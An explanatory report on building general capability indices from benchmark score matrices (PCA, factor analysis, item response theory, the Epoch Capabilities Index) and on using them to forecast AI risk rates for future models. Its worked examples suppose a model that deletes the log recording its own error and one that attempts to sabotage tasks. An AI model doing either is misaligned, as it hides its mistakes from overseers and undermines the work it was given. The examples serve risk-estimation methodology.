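# Latent capability factors from benchmark scores as a general capability index for AI risk estimates

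## What a capability index is and why a risk estimate might use one

A capability index is a single number that measures an AI model's general ability. Researchers compute it from the model's scores on many tests and use it mostly to compare models and follow progress from year to year. It may also help estimate risk, where analysts face a problem that more testing of the same model cannot solve.

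Suppose a tester gives a model the same office task 1,000 times, and in 12 of the runs the model deletes the log file that records its own error. The rate is 1.2%, with an uncertainty of roughly 0.7% to 2.1% because the number of runs is limited. That range applies only to this model, on this task, with these tools. If the developer releases a successor six months later, the 1,000 runs put no statistical bound on the successor's rate, which could be 0.1% or 10%. Someone who has to set a rule before the successor exists cannot test it. Success rates are limited in the same way, since the share of simulated network intrusions that one model completes applies only to that model.

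One way around this is to express the rate as a function of a quantity that every model has. The analyst measures the rate on a number of existing models, plots it against the quantity, fits a curve, and reads the curve at the new model's value. The estimate needs a prediction interval, the range in which the new model's rate should fall, and that interval can be wide even where the curve appears to fit well. Release date is the easiest quantity to get, but a flagship and a cheap small model can come out in the same week. Size might do better, but developers of leading models mostly do not publish it, as Zhu (2026) notes in *One Capability or Many*. Anyone can compute a capability index from public scores, perhaps before anyone has run the slower tests for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm if used, such as carrying out a network attack.

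This helps only if the rate follows the index in the same way for models from different developers. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size or version. Training data and safety training stay roughly constant within a family, so a smooth curve there is weak evidence about another developer's models.

### The table behind the number

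A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as graduate-level science questions or command-line system administration jobs, with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark battery is a set of benchmarks whose scores a researcher analyses together. A score matrix is a table of these scores, with one model in each row and one benchmark in each column. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, treats a table of this kind as the product of every AI evaluation.

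A row of scores may describe a model together with its software or settings. In tests where a model acts over many steps, the row describes the model plus its scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and manages its steps. If the scaffold contributes to the score, some of the "ability" in that row belongs to the scaffold, as the Stanford chapter warns. This matters a good deal for risk estimates because an attacker may use a better scaffold than the tester did. In Zhu's data, each row is a model at one setting of reasoning effort, so the same model can appear several times.

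The table is also incomplete. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, assembled 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025 and could fill only 42% of the cells. Zhu started from a public leaderboard with 548 configurations, of which 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Anson Ho and colleagues observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that each benchmark gives only a narrow picture of ability. A benchmark also stops separating models once they all score near the ceiling, so testers replace it with a harder one, which few people run on old models. Old models therefore lack scores on hard benchmarks and new models lack scores on easy ones, so the missing cells are not a random sample.

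### From a table to one number

The simplest index is a plain average of each model's benchmark scores. It gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever the benchmark measures, and it is misleading when two models have taken different tests. The two main alternatives each address one of these weaknesses.

Principal component analysis (PCA) can choose the weights for combining benchmark scores into one index. It first standardises each benchmark to the same mean and spread, then finds the weights that make the weighted sum of scores vary as much as possible from model to model. That sum is the first principal component, or PC1, and the weights are called loadings. A benchmark whose scores move independently of the rest gets a small loading. Often, though, PC1 is close to a plain average of the standardised scores. Krakauer ran PCA on five benchmarks and 19 models, none of them current now,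 and the loadings all fell between 0.44 and 0.46, while five equal weights would each be 0.447. Standard PCA also needs a score for every model on every benchmark, which is why Krakauer's analysis included only 19 of the original 39 models.

Factor analysis is closely related to PCA. It models each score as a weighted latent factor, an unobserved quantity inferred from the correlations among the scores, plus a part specific to the benchmark. The weight linking a benchmark to the factor is called its loading, and a general factor is one on which every benchmark in the battery loads positively. Zhu prefers factor analysis because a principal component mixes what the benchmarks share with what is specific to each. On Zhu's data, PC1 accounts for 79.4% of the total variance, while the first of three factors accounts for 74.5% of the common variance, the part that the benchmarks share. These percentages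 are not directly comparable because their denominators differ.

Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, can compare models that have taken different tests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes it as a set of techniques for jointly learning the ability of respondents and the difficulty of items from the outcomes. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and the expected score depends on the gap between them. In the version that Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose model A has taken only an easy benchmark and scored 80%, model B has taken only a hard one and scored 40%, and model C has taken both, scoring 85% on the easy one and 30% on the hard one. Averaging the scores puts A far ahead of B. An IRT model places B above A, because C beat A on the easy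 benchmark and B beat C on the hard one. This comparison requires C's scores to link the two tests, and it assumes that models differ only in a single ability. A one-ability IRT model returns one number per model even if the scores don't fit a single scale.

The unit of that scale is a convention. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI calls a bare value of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) "an abstract number". Epoch AI fits the index with an IRT model, and its *Overview* describes the index as a combination of 41 benchmarks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* contrasts the ECI with the time horizon, a measure from the AI testing organisation METR that expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete. The ECI lacks such a readable unit but can include many more benchmarks. To use such an index for risk, an analyst therefore has to tie its values to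 measured rates.

### The positive manifold

A single number per model makes sense only because scores on different benchmarks are closely related. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means no relation. For benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was still 0.68. In Zhu's July 2026 snapshot, every pair among the twelve benchmarks correlated positively, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold, and the mean correlation was 0.79.

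The English psychologist Spearman reported the pattern for people in *General Intelligence* (1904). One of the groups he studied was the boys of a preparatory school, whom he compared on classics, French, English, mathematics, the ability to tell musical tones apart, and musical talent. All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.40 between the two musical measures to 0.83 between classics and French. He concluded that different branches of intellectual activity share "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

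How strong a general factor looks depends on simple arithmetic. If every pair among k benchmarks correlates at r, then PC1 holds this share of the variance:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Standardising gives each of k benchmarks one unit of variance. If every pair has correlation r, the first principal component (PC1) captures 1 + (k − 1)r of the k units. For five benchmarks with r = 0.7, that is 3.8 of 5 units, or 76%. When correlations differ between pairs, using their mean in the formula gives a lower bound on PC1's share, and the actual share tends to be close to it for real sets of benchmarks. After Krakauer removed the time trend from the five benchmarks, their mean correlation was 0.71. The formula then gives 77%, which matches the PCA result.

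A large PC1 share is thus mostly another way of expressing the average correlation between benchmarks, not a separate finding. The share also depends on the number of benchmarks. With no correlation at all, PC1 would still hold 20% of the variance in a battery of five, but only 2.5% in a battery of forty. Even at 76%, as in the five-benchmark example, PC1 leaves a typical error of about half a standard deviation on any single benchmark, which matters to an analyst who cares about one ability in one model. The formula also covers only benchmarks inside the battery, so the 76% can't be used to determine whether an outside test, such as one of network intrusion skill, correlates with PC1 at 0.9 or at 0.2.

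### A summary or a cause

Spearman wrote that identifying the nature of the common element would be "a later and very different task". He compared it to two men whose fortunes rise and fall together because both own shares in the same stock, and then to the supposed link between the weather and sunspots, which would involve a more complicated set of forces. Correlations alone do not distinguish the cases. Krakauer makes the same distinction in modern terms. Psychometric g is the first principal component of a set of tests, a statistical regularity that one can accept without believing in psychological g, which would be a real capacity that explains why the tests correlate.

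There is more reason to be cautious about the first component in AI models than in people. According to Krakauer, it typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in human test batteries, well below the AI figures. But AI models, unlike people, are engineered successors of one another. Early models were bad at everything and late models are good at most things, which raises every correlation in a table that spans several years. Developers also train on overlapping text from the internet and optimise for popular benchmarks.

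A capability index can predict dangerous abilities without causing them, just as a barometer predicts storms. But the prediction can fail if a developer trains hard on the benchmarks in the battery, because this raises the index and may not raise the abilities that used to rise with it. If a single underlying capacity drives both the benchmark scores and the dangerous abilities, a curve fitted to past models has a decent chance of still holding after a change in training methods. If the index only records how developers happened to build models over a few years, the curve may fail at the next change, which is when the analyst most needs it.

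### Capability and propensity

In AI evaluation, capability is whether a model can do something, and propensity is how often it does it when it can. A trade exam, for example, measures whether a locksmith can open a front door but is poor evidence of whether the locksmith burgles houses. Spearman, writing about how to choose candidates for a post, similarly distinguished general intelligence from qualities such as honesty and zeal, which an examiner would have to weigh separately.

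Most of the rates that worry a risk analyst combine how often a model attempts something harmful with how often it succeeds. Suppose a model attempts to sabotage a task in 2% of runs and succeeds in 30% of its attempts, so the tester observes successful sabotage in 0.6% of runs. If a more capable successor succeeds in 90% of attempts and makes them just as often, the observed rate triples to 1.8%. If better safety training has also cut the successor's attempts to 0.5% of runs, the rate falls to 0.45%, although the model is more capable. An index of benchmark scores might help forecast how often attempts succeed, but there is no obvious reason why it should forecast how often the model makes them.

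The label "safety benchmark" covers both tests of what a model knows and tests of how it behaves. The Stanford chapter lists WMDP and HarmBench under one heading. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. HarmBench is a set of prompts that test whether a model will produce harmful output on request. WMDP resembles an ordinary exam, so scores on it should probably rise with the general factor. On HarmBench, the right response is often a refusal, which a weak model can give as easily as a strong one.

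Researchers disagree about how useful a single score is. There is some evidence that one score is enough for prediction. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor with 75% of the variance across 156 language models and ten benchmarks, and Zhu's average of eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in held-out scores on professional and agentic work. Others think models have several abilities that a single score obscures. Using three factors instead of the average raised Zhu's figure from 77% to 81%, but the average did better under a different class of prediction method. Another interpretation is that the general factor mostly reflects model size and release date, and date alone accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's first factor. Even if one score predicted every benchmark, it might not measure propensity, or how often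 a model tries to carry out an attack. An index could then at best anchor the estimate of whether the model is able to carry out an attack, and propensity would need to be measured separately.

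## Predicting hard tasks from principal components of benchmark scores

A capability index can help with risk estimates only if it predicts results on tests that were not used to build it. The best evidence that benchmark scores can do this comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They reduced the scores of 77 language models on eight ordinary benchmarks to three principal components, then used these to predict how stronger models would do on harder tasks, including some that other researchers had called unpredictable. Most of the predictions were good, and they were usually much better than predictions from training compute.

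The strongest models in the study were GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 3.1, so its results come from systems that date from 2024 or earlier and are no longer current.

### Why training compute is not enough

Within a model family, error falls smoothly as training compute increases. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and a common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Llama-2-7B, the smallest model in Meta's Llama 2 family, has 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs.

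A curve fitted to one model family's training compute and benchmark scores does not predict another family's scores well. The largest BLOOM model used 4.6 times as much compute as Llama-2-7B but scored 31% on MMLU, compared with 44% for Llama-2-7B. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 58% with about a quarter of Llama-2-7B's compute, although that count leaves out the compute used to generate its synthetic training data. Fitting a separate curve for each family doesn't help much, because most families contain only three to five models.

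Ruan and colleagues proposed that all model families share the same few underlying capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. If so, an analyst can ignore compute, estimate the capabilities from benchmark scores, and fit one curve to all the families.

### The method

The score matrix covers 77 base models from 21 families. A base model has learned to predict text but has not been trained further as an assistant. The eight benchmarks are MMLU, ARC-C (school science), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), GSM8K (mathematics word problems), HumanEval (short programs), TruthfulQA (whether a model repeats common misconceptions) and XWinograd (identifying what a pronoun refers to, in several languages). Less than 1% of the cells were empty, far fewer than in Krakauer's table, and the researchers filled them with estimates from PC1.

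The first assumption is that a few numbers per model account for all eight scores:

B_i,m ≈ γ_i · S_m

Here B_i,m is the error of model m on benchmark i, and S_m is a list of K numbers that describe the model's capabilities. The list γ_i holds the loadings of benchmark i on each of the K capabilities, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Ruan and colleagues used PCA to find the loadings and set K to 3. PCA also makes S_m easy to calculate, since each entry is a weighted sum of the model's own benchmark results, so the method works for closed models such as GPT-4, whose developers do not publish the training compute.

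The first principal component (PC1) explained nearly 80% of the raw variance in benchmark scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. The researchers centred the scores but did not standardise them, so benchmarks with a wider spread of scores have more influence on the components. GSM8K has a loading of 0.55 on PC1, MMLU 0.45 and TruthfulQA 0.08. The second component contrasts mathematics and coding with common sense, with loadings of 0.43 for GSM8K, 0.40 for HumanEval and −0.62 for HellaSwag. The third is mostly HumanEval, which has a loading of 0.83. Ruan and colleagues call the three components general, reasoning and programming capability.

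The second assumption links capabilities to compute:

S_m ≈ θ_f log(C_m) + ν_f

C_m is the training compute of model m. For family f, θ_f gives the rate at which each capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and ν_f sets the starting level. To check this linear relationship, the researchers plotted PC1 against log compute in twelve families and found R-squared values (the share of variation that a straight line explains) between 0.94 and 1.00. High values are easy to get for Llama 2 and the first Qwen family, which have three models each, because three rising points tend to lie near a line. But the OPT and Pythia families have eight models each and reached 0.98 and 0.99.

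Ten times more compute raised PC1 by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family but by only 0.13 in the OPT family, a difference in efficiency that the hypothesis predicts. The other components have a less consistent relationship with compute. The second component rises with compute in Pythia, falls in Llama 2 and has no trend in Falcon, where Ruan and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.00. The equation permits this because θ_f has a separate entry for each component. But it means that families also differ in which capabilities improve with extra compute, and "efficiency" doesn't describe that difference well.

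The third assumption makes the prediction:

σ⁻¹(E_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

E_m is the model's error on the hard task, from 0 to 1. β is a list of weights, one per capability, and α is a constant. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and σ⁻¹ is its inverse. The equation has no term for the model's family, so it predicts the same error on the hard task for two models with the same three capabilities, whoever trained them. A risk estimate that covers several developers needs the same assumption.

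For the actual fit, the researchers used a slightly more general form:

E_m ≈ h σ(β · S_m + α)

The number h caps the error, so that a model with no relevant ability can still get some answers right. They restricted h to between 0.8 and 1, and it was 1 in most of the fits. Each hard task needs five fitted numbers: three weights, α and h. The plots show accuracy, which is one minus the error.

The quantity β · S_m + α has no natural unit, the same problem that the ECI has. Ruan and colleagues solve it by conversion. Among Llama 2 models, whose compute is public, they fit a straight line with slope w and intercept b that relates this quantity to log compute. They then solve the line for compute:

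log(Llama-2-equivalent compute) = (β · S_m + α − b) / w

The result is the compute that a model trained with the Llama 2 recipe would need to match model m on the task. This unit is easy to interpret, but each value applies to only one task because β changes with the task. A model might be equivalent to 10²³ Llama 2 FLOPs on unscrambling words and 10²⁴ on arithmetic.

### Tests on stronger models

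Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves on weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. By default, they fitted on the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and tested on the other 30. They computed the PCA loadings from the fitting set alone, so the stronger models did not influence the components. As a baseline, they fitted the same kind of curve to training compute.

The researchers first tried four tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Earlier work had labelled these tasks "emergent", meaning that small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. Sudden jumps would make risks hard to forecast, because tests on weak models would give no warning. With scores from dozens of models instead of five, the jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves. The researchers could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict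 where the rise would come.

For the two arithmetic tasks, the default split put many models with near-perfect scores in the fitting set, which made the prediction trivial. The researchers therefore cut the compute limit to a quarter of its default value and dropped GSM8K from the set of benchmarks.

The table gives typical errors on stronger models, in points out of 100. They are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Ruan and colleagues report.

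| Task | Curve on training compute | Curve on three components |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 6 |
| Persian question answering | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 9 | 5 |
| GSM8K, chain-of-thought | 21 | 8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 5 | 3 |
| MATH, hardest level | 11 | 5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 16 | 4 |

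The components predict better than training compute in every row, sometimes by a factor of three or four. But compute is a weak baseline because, as noted, the same number of FLOPs yields different amounts of capability in different model families. Model size, the paper's other baseline, did worse than compute on the emergent tasks. A plain average of the eight scores or the release date would have been harder to beat, but the paper used neither as a baseline. Zhu later found that a plain average predicted almost as well as three factors, which suggests that an average might have done well here too.

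How much an error matters also depends on the range of scores. On GPQA, no model scored much above 20 points after correction for guessing, so an error of 3 points is large relative to that range.

#### Agent tasks

The agent test comes closest to the dangerous capabilities that concern risk analysts, because network intrusion also requires using tools over many steps. AgentBench and AgentBoard contain tasks in which a model acts over many rounds. Ruan and colleagues repeated the PCA on models trained as assistants, including closed ones, and held out the top 10% of models on each benchmark.

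The typical error was 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 points on AgentBoard. The paper describes the GPT-4 prediction as precise, but the test set contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. A close fit on one or two models could be luck, and it isn't enough to estimate how far the next model might fall from the curve. In an appendix, the researchers held out 20% of the AgentBench models instead of 10%, and the curve then somewhat underestimated the stronger models, which is a worse error for a risk estimate than overestimating them.

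#### The gain from chain-of-thought

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Some researchers had argued that the technique helps only large models and that tests on small models can't reveal its value. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with direct answers and another to scores with chain-of-thought prompting.

At the capability of Llama-2-7B, the fitted curves give an accuracy of about 6% for direct answers and 17% with chain-of-thought. At the capability of Llama-2-70B, they give 17% and 61%. The gain from chain-of-thought grows from about 10 points to about 44, and the researchers could predict this growth from models that used no more training compute than Llama-2-7B. They also tried self-consistency, in which the model produces several chains of reasoning and the most common answer is used. This added less, about 12 points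 over a single chain at the capability of Llama-2-70B.

A dangerous-capability test that uses a plain prompt can understate what a skilled attacker would get from the same model, and the gap may widen as models improve. If the gap follows a curve, an analyst can estimate it in advance, at least for existing techniques.

#### The preregistered check

In May 2024 the researchers published their fitted equations, including every weight, and committed to testing them on future models. By 1 September 2024 they had collected 20 new base models from eight families, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-405B. On the emergent tasks, the equations extrapolated well to these models.

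The predictions were somewhat worse on GSM8K. The typical error for direct answers rose from 2.7 points on the original test models to 5.1 points once the new ones were included, and with chain-of-thought it rose from 6.9 points to 7.7. Ruan and colleagues say the direct-answer predictions were "a bit off", though still better than those from compute. The GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard results in the table are a weaker check, because the researchers fitted new curves for those benchmarks and raised the compute limit to get enough models that scored above chance.

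The preregistered check is the strongest evidence in the paper, because nobody could adjust the method after seeing the results. Its main weakness is that most of the new model families the paper names, such as Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Yi-1.5 and Gemma 2, came from developers already in the original 77 models. Jamba, a hybrid of two architectures, is an exception. The equations can predict a new model's hard score only after someone has run the model on the eight easy benchmarks.

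### One component or three

Ruan and colleagues give a good argument for using PC1 as a general measure of ability. Single benchmarks work only over a limited range. For example, HellaSwag saturates for large models, and small models score at chance on MMLU. PC1 varies smoothly over at least five orders of magnitude of compute, and its average within-family R-squared against log compute is 0.97, compared with 0.71 for MMLU.

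But their predictions also used components other than PC1. An appendix compares curves with one to four components. These are the typical errors on GSM8K for the original test models, again in points out of 100.

| Type of prompt | Training compute | 1 component | 2 components | 3 components | 4 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Chain-of-thought | 19.2 | 14.5 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
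| Chain-of-thought with self-consistency | 19.5 | 15.5 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 16.1 |

The first principal component (PC1) predicted hard-task scores better than compute did overall, but with chain-of-thought its error was about twice that of three components. On word unscrambling, PC1 did worse than compute, with a typical error of 16 points against 11, and adding a second component cut the error to 7. PC1 therefore explained 80% of the variance in the benchmark battery but missed much of what determined scores on tasks outside it.

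Adding components does not always improve predictions either. A fourth component reduced the chain-of-thought curve's error on the weak models from 5.6 points to 4.0, but the curve overfitted and missed the strong models by almost 17 points. The researchers say they chose three components partly because that number gave the best performance in most of their experiments, which means the errors on the test models influenced the choice. The errors in the original tests are probably slightly too low for that reason.

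The weights also differ by target, even between AgentBench and AgentBoard, which are the same broad kind of benchmark and have overlapping sets of models. Multiplying out the fitted equations gives a weight for each original benchmark. HumanEval matters for both agent tests, with a weight of 2.63 for AgentBench and 3.36 for AgentBoard. MMLU has a weight of 2.34 for AgentBench and −0.10 for AgentBoard, while GSM8K has weights of −0.42 and 2.28, respectively. If a model gains 20 points on GSM8K and its other scores stay the same, its predicted odds of success rise by roughly 58% on AgentBoard and fall by about 8% on AgentBench.

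Some of the weights can't be descriptions of ability. In the equation for three-digit subtraction, the largest weight by far is 34.27, for the multilingual pronoun test XWinograd, while ordinary Winogrande gets −7.96. This is probably because the benchmarks are so strongly correlated that even odd combinations of weights can fit the data well. Such an equation can predict well for models like those it was fitted to and still be fragile. If a new model scored 5 points higher on XWinograd for an unrelated reason, such as more multilingual training data, its predicted subtraction accuracy could jump from 50% to about 85%.

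This result supports the idea that ordinary benchmark scores contain enough information to predict harder tasks across families. The same procedure can be used for each task, but its weights have to be refitted each time. To predict network intrusion skill, for example, an analyst first needs intrusion scores for a fair number of models. A published index with fixed weights, such as the ECI, doesn't require this fitting.

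Fitting the curve may require only a small number of models. Ruan and colleagues used a criterion from the theory of experimental design to choose subsets of model families whose capabilities vary enough to estimate it. A set of 12 models chosen this way gave nearly the same chain-of-thought curves as all 47, while 16 models picked at random did much worse. This is one of the paper's more practical results, because tests of dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive. The chosen sets mix strong models, weak ones and code specialists, whereas testing only the latest flagships would cover a much narrower range of capabilities.

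### The limits of the evidence

Every target in the study was a capability score, and none measured propensity.

TruthfulQA, the benchmark in the battery closest to a test of behaviour, gives some reason for caution. In the published score table, Pythia models score steadily lower as they grow, from 48% for the smallest to 33% for the largest, while Qwen1.5 models score higher with size, from 38% to 60%. On most of the other benchmarks, families improve at different rates. A single index that goes up with compute in every family cannot reproduce the opposite trends on TruthfulQA.

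The split between weak and strong models also only partly tests whether the curve transfers across families. Some test models, such as the two bigger Llama 2 models, are larger versions of models in the fitting set. Others, such as Llama 3, Yi and the first Qwen family, do test transfer, because the fitting set included no models from their families. The paper reports one error for the whole test set, so readers cannot tell how much worse the unfamiliar families did.

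The prediction also partly failed on at least one task, transliteration into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the curve missed the trend of the stronger models. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the eight benchmarks may not cover the relevant skill. This is plausible, and the same problem is the main worry in predicting dangerous capabilities. Writing a working exploit may depend on specialised knowledge that no general benchmark measures, and an analyst would find this out only after the prediction had failed.

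The researchers also acknowledge that they used simple prompts and agent software, and that they assumed no benchmark questions leaked into the training data. They leave fine-tuning and heavy computation when answering to future work. These gaps matter more now than in 2024, because developers of current models rely heavily on reinforcement learning and on long reasoning before each answer.

### Extensions to more benchmarks and families

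Later work has mostly tried to improve predictions of capability from compute. *Sloth* (2024) fits scaling laws in which benchmarks and model families share a few latent skills, so data on one benchmark helps estimate the others. It predicts the scores of larger models from their parameter count and training data, and the predicted skills also help predict performance on coding and emotional-intelligence tasks.

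Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, fitted a related statistical model to 12 benchmarks and hundreds of language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Each language model's skills are the sum of a set of values shared by its whole family and a part that depends on its size and training data in the same way for every family. A benchmark score then follows a logistic curve in the skills, with a floor for guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options. They criticise Ruan and colleagues for fitting separate scaling coefficients to each pair of family and benchmark, which they say produces a poor fit and weak predictions. This criticism seems to apply to predicting capability from compute, and much less to predicting hard benchmark scores from easy ones, where all families share the same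 weights.

Cai and colleagues make a more useful addition for risk estimates, which is prediction intervals for models that nobody has evaluated. Ruan and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for some of their curves and say that the observed scores fall inside them, but their main results are average errors. Cai and colleagues model the family values as draws from a normal distribution, so the spread among known families can widen the interval for an unknown one. This requires enough families, and the statistical guarantees hold only as the number of families grows large. Cai and colleagues also treat the families as a convenient grouping and do not claim they are a random sample of all possible families. Models from a new developer with an unusual training recipe could therefore fall outside their intervals more often than the stated coverage suggests. The method also requires the size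 and training data of each model, which rules out most closed models.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared the PCA-based observational approach with a structured capabilities model on leaderboard data. His model treats scale as an input to capabilities and allows for measurement error in the scores. It predicted held-out subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard from the other subtasks more accurately than the observational approach did. Kearns argues that PCA generalises less well to new benchmarks because it fits all the variation in the observed ones, including noise. He also argues that PC1 is largely a proxy for model size. The results so far suggest that latent factors can help predict hard tasks, but that PCA may not be the best way to extract them.

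Cai and colleagues and Kearns both used leaderboard scores for open models, so their results are only indirect evidence about the closed flagship models of 2025 and 2026. Zhu's test on professional and agentic work is the closest evidence on current systems. It suggests that ordinary benchmarks still predict harder tasks, although the unexplained part is a lot to leave uncertain if the task is dangerous.

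## Putting models and benchmarks on one scale with item response theory

Ruan and colleagues had an almost complete score matrix, but a matrix that covers several years has many more gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fill only 19% of the cells. IRT can handle these gaps because it is fitted only to the scores that exist.

Sparse data is also a good reason to settle for a single scale, since a rough estimate of one ability may be more useful than two abilities that researchers can't estimate. With one ability per model and two numbers per benchmark, this table has about five scores for each of the 255 unknowns. A second ability would add more than 200 unknowns and leave fewer than three scores for each.

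### From single questions to whole benchmarks

IRT began with single questions. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which has one parameter per question, its difficulty. For a test-taker with ability C and a question with difficulty D:

P(correct) = σ(C − D)

Here σ is the logistic function from the previous section. The chance of a correct answer is 50% if C equals D, 73% if C is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher. Nobody observes C or D directly, so statisticians estimate them by finding the abilities and difficulties that make the actual pattern of right and wrong answers most likely.

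The Rasch model assumes that every question separates strong test-takers from weak ones equally well. Some questions don't. If the answer key is wrong, for example, a strong test-taker may fail the question as often as a weak one. The two-parameter model therefore adds a slope, α, for each question:

P(correct) = σ(α(C − D))

When a model's ability rises from one unit below the difficulty to one unit above it, its chance of a correct answer rises from 45% to 55% if the slope is 0.2, and from 12% to 88% if the slope is 2.

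The slope and difficulty also determine how much a question helps in estimating a model's ability. The information a question gives is α²P(1 − P), where α is the slope and P is the chance of a correct answer. The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information. If all questions have a slope of 1 and a model has a 50% chance on each, 100 questions give a standard error of 0.2. If it has a 95% chance on each, the same precision takes about 526 questions. A tester who already knows the difficulties can therefore skip most of the questions that are easy for the model and lose little precision.

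Researchers have used item response theory to shorten language-model tests. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work including *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), on evaluating language models with fewer examples, and a 2025 paper on adaptive testing, which chooses each question based on the answers so far. Shorter tests could be especially useful for measuring dangerous capabilities, where a single task may take hours to run.

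Ho and colleagues kept the two-parameter formula but replaced single questions with whole benchmarks, because results for individual questions are often unavailable while average scores are easy to find. The slope then mostly reflects how much the questions in a benchmark vary in difficulty. For example, if a benchmark has two questions, each with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, a model whose ability improves from −2 to 2 raises its expected score from 12% to 88%. If their difficulties are instead −2 and 2, the same improvement raises the score only from 26% to 74%.

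Ho and colleagues point out that, with this shortcut, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty doubles its weight in the fit, even though the questions are the same. The index therefore depends partly on how benchmark makers divide their questions into benchmarks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index step by step

The ECI uses the same formula, with one capability for each model m and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark b:

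expected score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the ECI value. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores and not release dates, developers or training compute. Any steady rise in the index over time is therefore a finding rather than an assumption built into the model.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. To see how many points a model must gain to go from 20% to 80%, turn the formula around:

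ln(score / (1 − score)) = α_b(C_m − D_b)

At 80% the left side is ln 4, or 1.386, and at 20% it is −1.386. The gap is 2.773, so the model must gain 2.773 / α_b points:

- WeirdML: 2.773 / 0.08 ≈ 35 points
- ARC-AGI: 2.773 / 0.21 ≈ 13 points

The table gives the scores that Epoch AI expects on each benchmark.

| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
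| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty better than WeirdML does, but it stops being useful sooner. The best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, their scores would rise from 20% to 80% in about a year on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.

#### Linking models that took different tests

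We can apply the formula to the first section's example, in which model A scored 80% on an easy benchmark, B scored 40% on a hard one, and C scored 85% on the easy benchmark and 30% on the hard one. We assume both slopes are 1 to keep the arithmetic short.

C's 85% puts it 1.73 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty, and its 30% puts it 0.85 below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 2.58 units harder. A's 80% puts it 1.39 above the easy benchmark. B's 40% puts it 0.41 below the hard benchmark, and so 2.17 above the easy one, which is about 0.8 units ahead of A. The same numbers can be used to predict the missing scores. For example, A should get about 23% on the hard benchmark.

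Real links can be much longer. In an early table of the index, Epoch AI lists scores of 17% for Llama-2-7B on GSM8K and 25% for GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. GPT-4 links the two models because it was tested on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, a mock competition exam that GPT-5 was also tested on. The link is weak because GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock exam. Both scores are on the flat ends of the curve, where a small error in the score becomes a big error in capability. With a slope of 1, three extra percentage points shift the estimate by 0.12 units for a model at 50%, and by 0.5 for one at 92%.

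Only five models in that table have scores on both GSM8K and the mock exam, and all five got at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the exam. The link between the two therefore has to come mostly from benchmarks of intermediate difficulty, which is a good reason to keep such benchmarks in the battery after the best models have saturated them.

#### What goes into the fit

Epoch AI collects scores from its own runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. The fit can safely skip missing scores only if, given a model's capability, the gaps are unrelated to how well it would have done. If a developer publishes only its best results, the missing scores are mostly low, and the model's index comes out too high. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges this problem and describes the other two sources as the remedy, since Epoch AI and the leaderboards report results whatever the outcome.

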